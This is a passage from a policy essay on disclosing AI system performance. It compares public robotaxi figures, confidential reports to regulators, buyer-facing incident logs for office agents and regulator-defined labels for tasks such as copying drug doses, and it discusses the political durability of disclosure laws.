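Public disclosure is easiest to justify when strangers bear the risk, as with robotaxis. The figures needn't be detailed. A city could learn much more than it knows now from the hours of remote supervision per 1,000 miles and the number of wrong answers that affected safety, and neither figure would reveal how the software works. Disclosure can also lead to stronger rules. Dranove and Jin say that a requirement to disclose cars' rollover risk, which Congress passed in 2000, encouraged minimum standards five years later.

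If reports are confidential, a regulator can demand the details that companies most want to protect, including the rates by city and cause. California now asks for some information about remote assistance this way. But everyone else has to trust the regulator to understand the figures and act on them. A regulator could partly compensate by publishing industry-wide totals.

Disclosure to buyers fits ordinary office agents best. The buyer has money at stake, can ask for a test on its own documents, and can require new figures after each major update. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, deployers demand access to incident logs and a right to independent assessment, so that they don't depend on the developer's goodwill after a failure. A large hospital group could insist on such terms today, but a single clinic probably couldn't, which is the main reason to put them into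 law.

Labels suit tasks such as copying drug doses, where an unnoticed error does serious harm and many customers use the system in much the same way. The regulator names the task, the harm and the test, so customers can compare the results. Checking each label before a sale costs more, but only a few uses need one. Regulators would struggle to keep the list of those uses current, and developers might describe a listed use as something else.

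These designs can work together. The dose-copying software could carry a label, its developer could give each hospital more detailed figures, and the hospital could report its own catch rate to a health regulator.

The four aren't equally easy to adopt or keep politically. Dranove and Jin cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson's argument that disclosure laws are hard to pass because millions of people each benefit a little, while a few motivated companies bear the cost. California's disengagement reports also benefited many people a little, and the companies' opposition helped to end them. Hospitals, insurers and unions are better organised than pedestrians, so rules that serve buyers and operators may last longer than rules that serve only the public.
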